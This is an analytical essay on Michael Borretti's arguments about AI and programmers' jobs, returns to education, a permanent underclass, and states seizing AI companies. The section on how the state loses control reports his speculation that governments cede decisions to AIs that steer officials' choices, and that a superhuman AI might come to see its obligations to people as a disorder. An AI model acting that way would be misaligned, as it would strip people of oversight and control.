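
Code also has checks that prose lacks. A program with a mismatched type may not compile, while a paragraph with a false "therefore" shows no sign of the error. Borretti's Austral compiler would reject code that leaves a file open, no matter who wrote it. Tests can catch more errors. According to O'Reilly, the success rate for builds on CircleCI, a service that runs builds and tests automatically, was 70.8%, a five-year low. That may mean worse code is being submitted, but the checks are stopping some of it.

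Compilers and tests can only compare a program with what somebody has written down. The bugs left in Borretti's compiled Rust code usually came from a misunderstood specification. An agent that misunderstands the specification can repeat the mistake in its tests, which will then pass.

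## What he expects for programmers' jobs

*Human Bottlenecks* ends hopefully, with Borretti rejecting the popular view that human capital (people's skills and knowledge) is becoming worthless. He thinks education is more valuable than it used to be, because AI offers the most to intelligent, educated people with "working reward circuitry". About a month later he published a much darker essay, in which neither education nor wealth protects anyone.

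### Returns to education

Borretti makes the hopeful claim in the last sentence of the essay and gives no data for it. It follows from his view that AI can't supply the knowledge or intelligence a person lacks. He doesn't mention programmers, but one could infer that those who understand software well will get more out of coding agents than those who don't.

Economists call the extra income that extra schooling brings "returns to education", and higher productivity doesn't guarantee those returns. Suppose an educated programmer produces 100 units of work a day and a less educated one produces 50. If AI raises them to 200 and 75, the gap grows from 50 to 125. If AI raises both to 200, the gap disappears and schooling no longer brings extra income. Wages may not rise with output either, since a firm whose programmers each do twice as much may decide it needs fewer of them.

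The corollary depends on AI being a complement to human intelligence rather than a substitute for it, a distinction that UnHerd (2026) borrows from economics. A complement makes people who are already capable more productive. The evidence from programming is mixed, since less experienced developers gained more than more experienced ones in Cui and colleagues' experiments.

*Can the Recovery Mechanism Survive AI?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the corollary. When factories replaced artisans, schools produced engineers, and when computers replaced clerks, universities produced programmers. But AI works at every level of cognitive skill, so schools may have no higher level left to prepare people for.

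Both could be right for a while. A programmer with ten years of experience can already judge an agent's work, but a student still has to get that experience, and may struggle to if firms give the easy tasks to agents. Testing the corollary for programmers would require separate figures on pay and employment for beginners and experienced developers.

### If AI can do all the work

In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, Borretti assumes that AI can do all cognitive and physical work at least as well as people, and more cheaply. He says he can't prove this will happen, but finds it absurd to think it can't. He aims to show that everything else follows if it does.

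In Borretti's argument, programmers lose their jobs almost immediately. He never singles them out, but his premise covers cognitive work, which includes programming, and companies seeking profit replace nearly all their staff. The essay therefore gives little independent reason to expect programmers to lose their jobs. It is mostly about who else loses power after workers do.

Some people might still find work in what he calls the relational economy, where customers pay to deal with a human, or as doctors who take the legal blame for an AI's decisions. Social mobility would end, because talented people would have no careers to climb. In his newsletter, Borretti (2026) is pessimistic even about the relational economy, because people seem to prefer convenience to human relationships. He also argues there that drudgery and meaningful work are about equally hard to automate, so the technology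 that removes one will remove the other. By that argument, programmers can't expect agents to take over the form fields and leave them the interesting design work.

Borretti says that people could still buy things if nobody had a job, because the government could keep money moving. In his example, the government buys missiles, and the payment passes through factories, smelters and mines, all run by AIs that trade with each other. The government taxes these transactions and pays welfare, which people spend on food and rent. This explains where the money could come from, but not why a government would go on paying people it no longer needs.

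### Why shares would not protect anyone

He then pictures the economy as a pyramid, with AIs and robots at the base, the state at the top, and a very thin layer of AI company shareholders in between. The machines do the work and the state enforces property rights. The shareholders do nothing necessary, because AIs can also run the companies and the state can give orders to the AIs directly.

In his example, a country at war wants to requisition planes and factories. The owners complain and sue. The state arrests them and takes their shares. The AI running the arms manufacturer Raytheon now has a board of generals and members of Congress, and it goes back to building missiles.

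One objection is that countries that respect property do better than those that seize it. Borretti replies that this is true today because people create the wealth, and they work less hard if they expect the state to take the proceeds. He argues that aligned AIs, which reliably do what they are told, would keep working whoever owned them. He compares them to bees, which carry on after someone takes their honey. His argument depends heavily on this claim, because it removes the main economic cost of expropriation.

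He thinks the disagreement is mainly about the political power of the rich, and he had just defended his view of it in another essay, *On Vulgar Materialism*. There he recalls people who thought the moneyed classes would prevent a European war in 1914, and others who thought Russia's oligarchs would stop the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Both wars went ahead. He concedes that lobbying sometimes works, but notes that a company can't tax or arrest anyone, and that Pfizer loses if the US drug regulator rejects a medicine the company has spent billions testing.

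These cases show that a determined government can overrule the rich, but they are weaker evidence that governments will want to take everything the rich have. In peacetime, AIs might already be filling the government's orders and paying its taxes. Seizing the shares would then gain the government the dividends and an end to some lawsuits. War gives it a stronger motive, but it can also requisition a factory and later return it. Owners might therefore stay rich for a long time under Borretti's premise, so the premise supports a weaker conclusion than the one in his title.

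### How the state loses control

In the last step, Borretti argues that the government loses control too. People need sleep, know far less than the AIs and are the slowest part of any military decision. A state that leaves more decisions to AI can respond to an attack before its own leaders are awake. Competition therefore favours states that remove people from the process, even if nobody wanted this. Eventually officials choose from a list of options the AIs have written, and the AIs already know which one the officials will choose.

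He doubts that alignment would prevent this. A superhuman mind might come to regard its obligations to people as a disorder to cure. Even if it stayed obedient, people would depend on machines they could not resist. His story about the shareholders assumes that AI obeys, but here he questions whether it will. These positions are compatible because he thinks people lose either way, but he needs a separate argument for each.

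The passage about what such a mind would value is the more speculative of the two. In a newsletter post of 16 November, Borretti wrote that we can deduce very little from the definition of superintelligence about what one would look like.

### Whether the two essays conflict

Borretti writes in the May essay that education is worth more than before, and in the June essay that it no longer improves a person's prospects. Both claims can be right if they concern different kinds of AI. The first kind still needs a capable person to ask the question and judge the answer, while the second works without anyone's help. The returns to education could rise as the first kind improves, then collapse when the second arrives.

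Borretti doesn't make this distinction in either essay, but he comes near it in May when he asks what use the human is if the AI does all the thinking. One reader of that essay went further and compared human minds to Swiss watches. Quartz watches made the skill of the best watchmakers irrelevant to accuracy without needing better gears.

In June, Borretti allowed for a middle case in which people keep productive niches alongside AI because of comparative advantage. This is David Ricardo's idea that two parties can both gain from trade, even if one is better at everything, because each can specialize in whatever it gives up the least to produce. Borretti said he had to be convinced that this outcome is likely, and invited someone to make a rigorous argument for it. The theory doesn't guarantee that a person's wage would cover food and rent.

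By November, Borretti was treating the matter as open. In his newsletter post *Possible Futures*, he asks whether AI will become massively better than people at almost all cognitive tasks or stall and stay worse at some of them, and whether it will still automate almost all jobs if it stalls. This comes closest to separating the two kinds of AI, but he puts it as a question.

Borretti gives no probabilities in either essay. His only date is 2036, "likely earlier", for a scenario in which businesses have replaced most workers. In May he gave no year for the biotechnology that might lift people's internal limits. If the 2036 date is right, a student who begins a four-year degree in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2030 and have about six years to work before most workers are replaced. But the date is part of a scenario, and in August Borretti argued that superintelligence is not inevitable.

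### What he has since written about programming

Borretti's most direct remarks on programmers' work are in the newsletter. In October he recalled thinking, "some years ago, when it became clear that AI would solve software engineering", that he would be happy to manage AI agents at work, describing what he wanted and letting them write the code. In his own time he would keep designing languages, reading papers and writing code for his small projects, because he enjoyed it.

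He presents this as his past thinking. He then argues that people can sustain such interests only in a community that shares them, and that AI dissolves those communities. A programmer could therefore keep a salary and still lose much of what made the work worthwhile. In September he had written that he had gone from generally optimistic about AI to extremely concerned, and that his views had shifted on subjects including economics and software engineering.

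In *Taking AI Seriously*, published in November, he mocked the advice that programmers give each other about AI. At first they said autocomplete was useful but a person had to know the whole repository. Later they said agents were useful but somebody had to review and refactor the code. Now they say the hard part was never the code but the tacit knowledge needed to talk to customers. He compares this to the propaganda of a country losing a war, which reports victories closer and closer to its own capital. He thinks most of the advice assumes that the technology will stop improving.

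Borretti's own claim about education seems open to the same complaint. In May he argued that people need knowledge to judge an AI's answers, which is much like saying that somebody still has to review the code. He expected this limit to last because long-term memory is inside the brain. But if an AI can judge its own answers well enough, an employer may no longer need the person's memory. The mockery also doesn't prove the latest advice wrong, since programmers may have underestimated AI several times and still be right about customers.

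### The case for owning capital

Others who expect AI to replace labour draw the opposite conclusion about wealth. They think capital, meaning factories, data centres, software and the money to buy them, will matter more than ever.

Talent is hard to buy at present. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, started two years before SpaceX and had better funding for most of its history, yet SpaceX far outperformed it. Talented people are rare, hard for others to recognize, and often more attached to a mission than to a salary. An AI that could do a researcher's work would be easier to buy, because anyone who could pay for the chips could run another copy. Money would then buy results much more reliably, while people without it could no longer sell their labour. Those who were already rich would have a lasting advantage.

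In this view, as in Borretti's, governments lose a reason to care about ordinary people once they stop needing them as workers and soldiers. The two views differ on whether property rights will outlast the owners' usefulness. The case for capital assumes they will, and that companies and countries will have to attract investors because AI is expensive to build. Borretti thinks a state that wants a data centre can take it.

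History offers some support for each view. In *The Great Leveler*, Walter Scheidel attributes the large past falls in inequality to total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics. Deliberate redistribution in peacetime hardly ever achieved as much, which suggests that the owners of AI could keep their wealth. But Borretti expects them to lose it in a war, and total war is one of Scheidel's four causes.

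### How quickly the change might come

City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* quotes a writer who says most economists and AI experts don't expect a permanent underclass. The article agrees, but warns that remedies such as a universal basic income could create an underclass of their own. Such an expert consensus counts against Borretti's premise but doesn't settle what would follow if the premise came true.

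Even very capable AI might change companies slowly. A company benefits less from it while its staff are learning to use it, or if its goals are too rigid.

Some of a programmer's work is also harder to check than the rest. Programmers can test whether a function returns the right number, but not whether a company should build the product. Slow adaptation may help explain why the firms in Chen and Stratton's study gained more code than finished projects. If firms keep adapting slowly, capable programmers could continue to gain from AI well past 2036, and the May essay would describe most of their careers better than the June one.

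Borretti would probably answer that organizations slow to adapt will be at a disadvantage to faster competitors. A firm that replaces its engineers sooner has lower costs, but it also risks shipping software that nobody has checked. A firm could therefore lose out to competitors by moving too early as well as too late.
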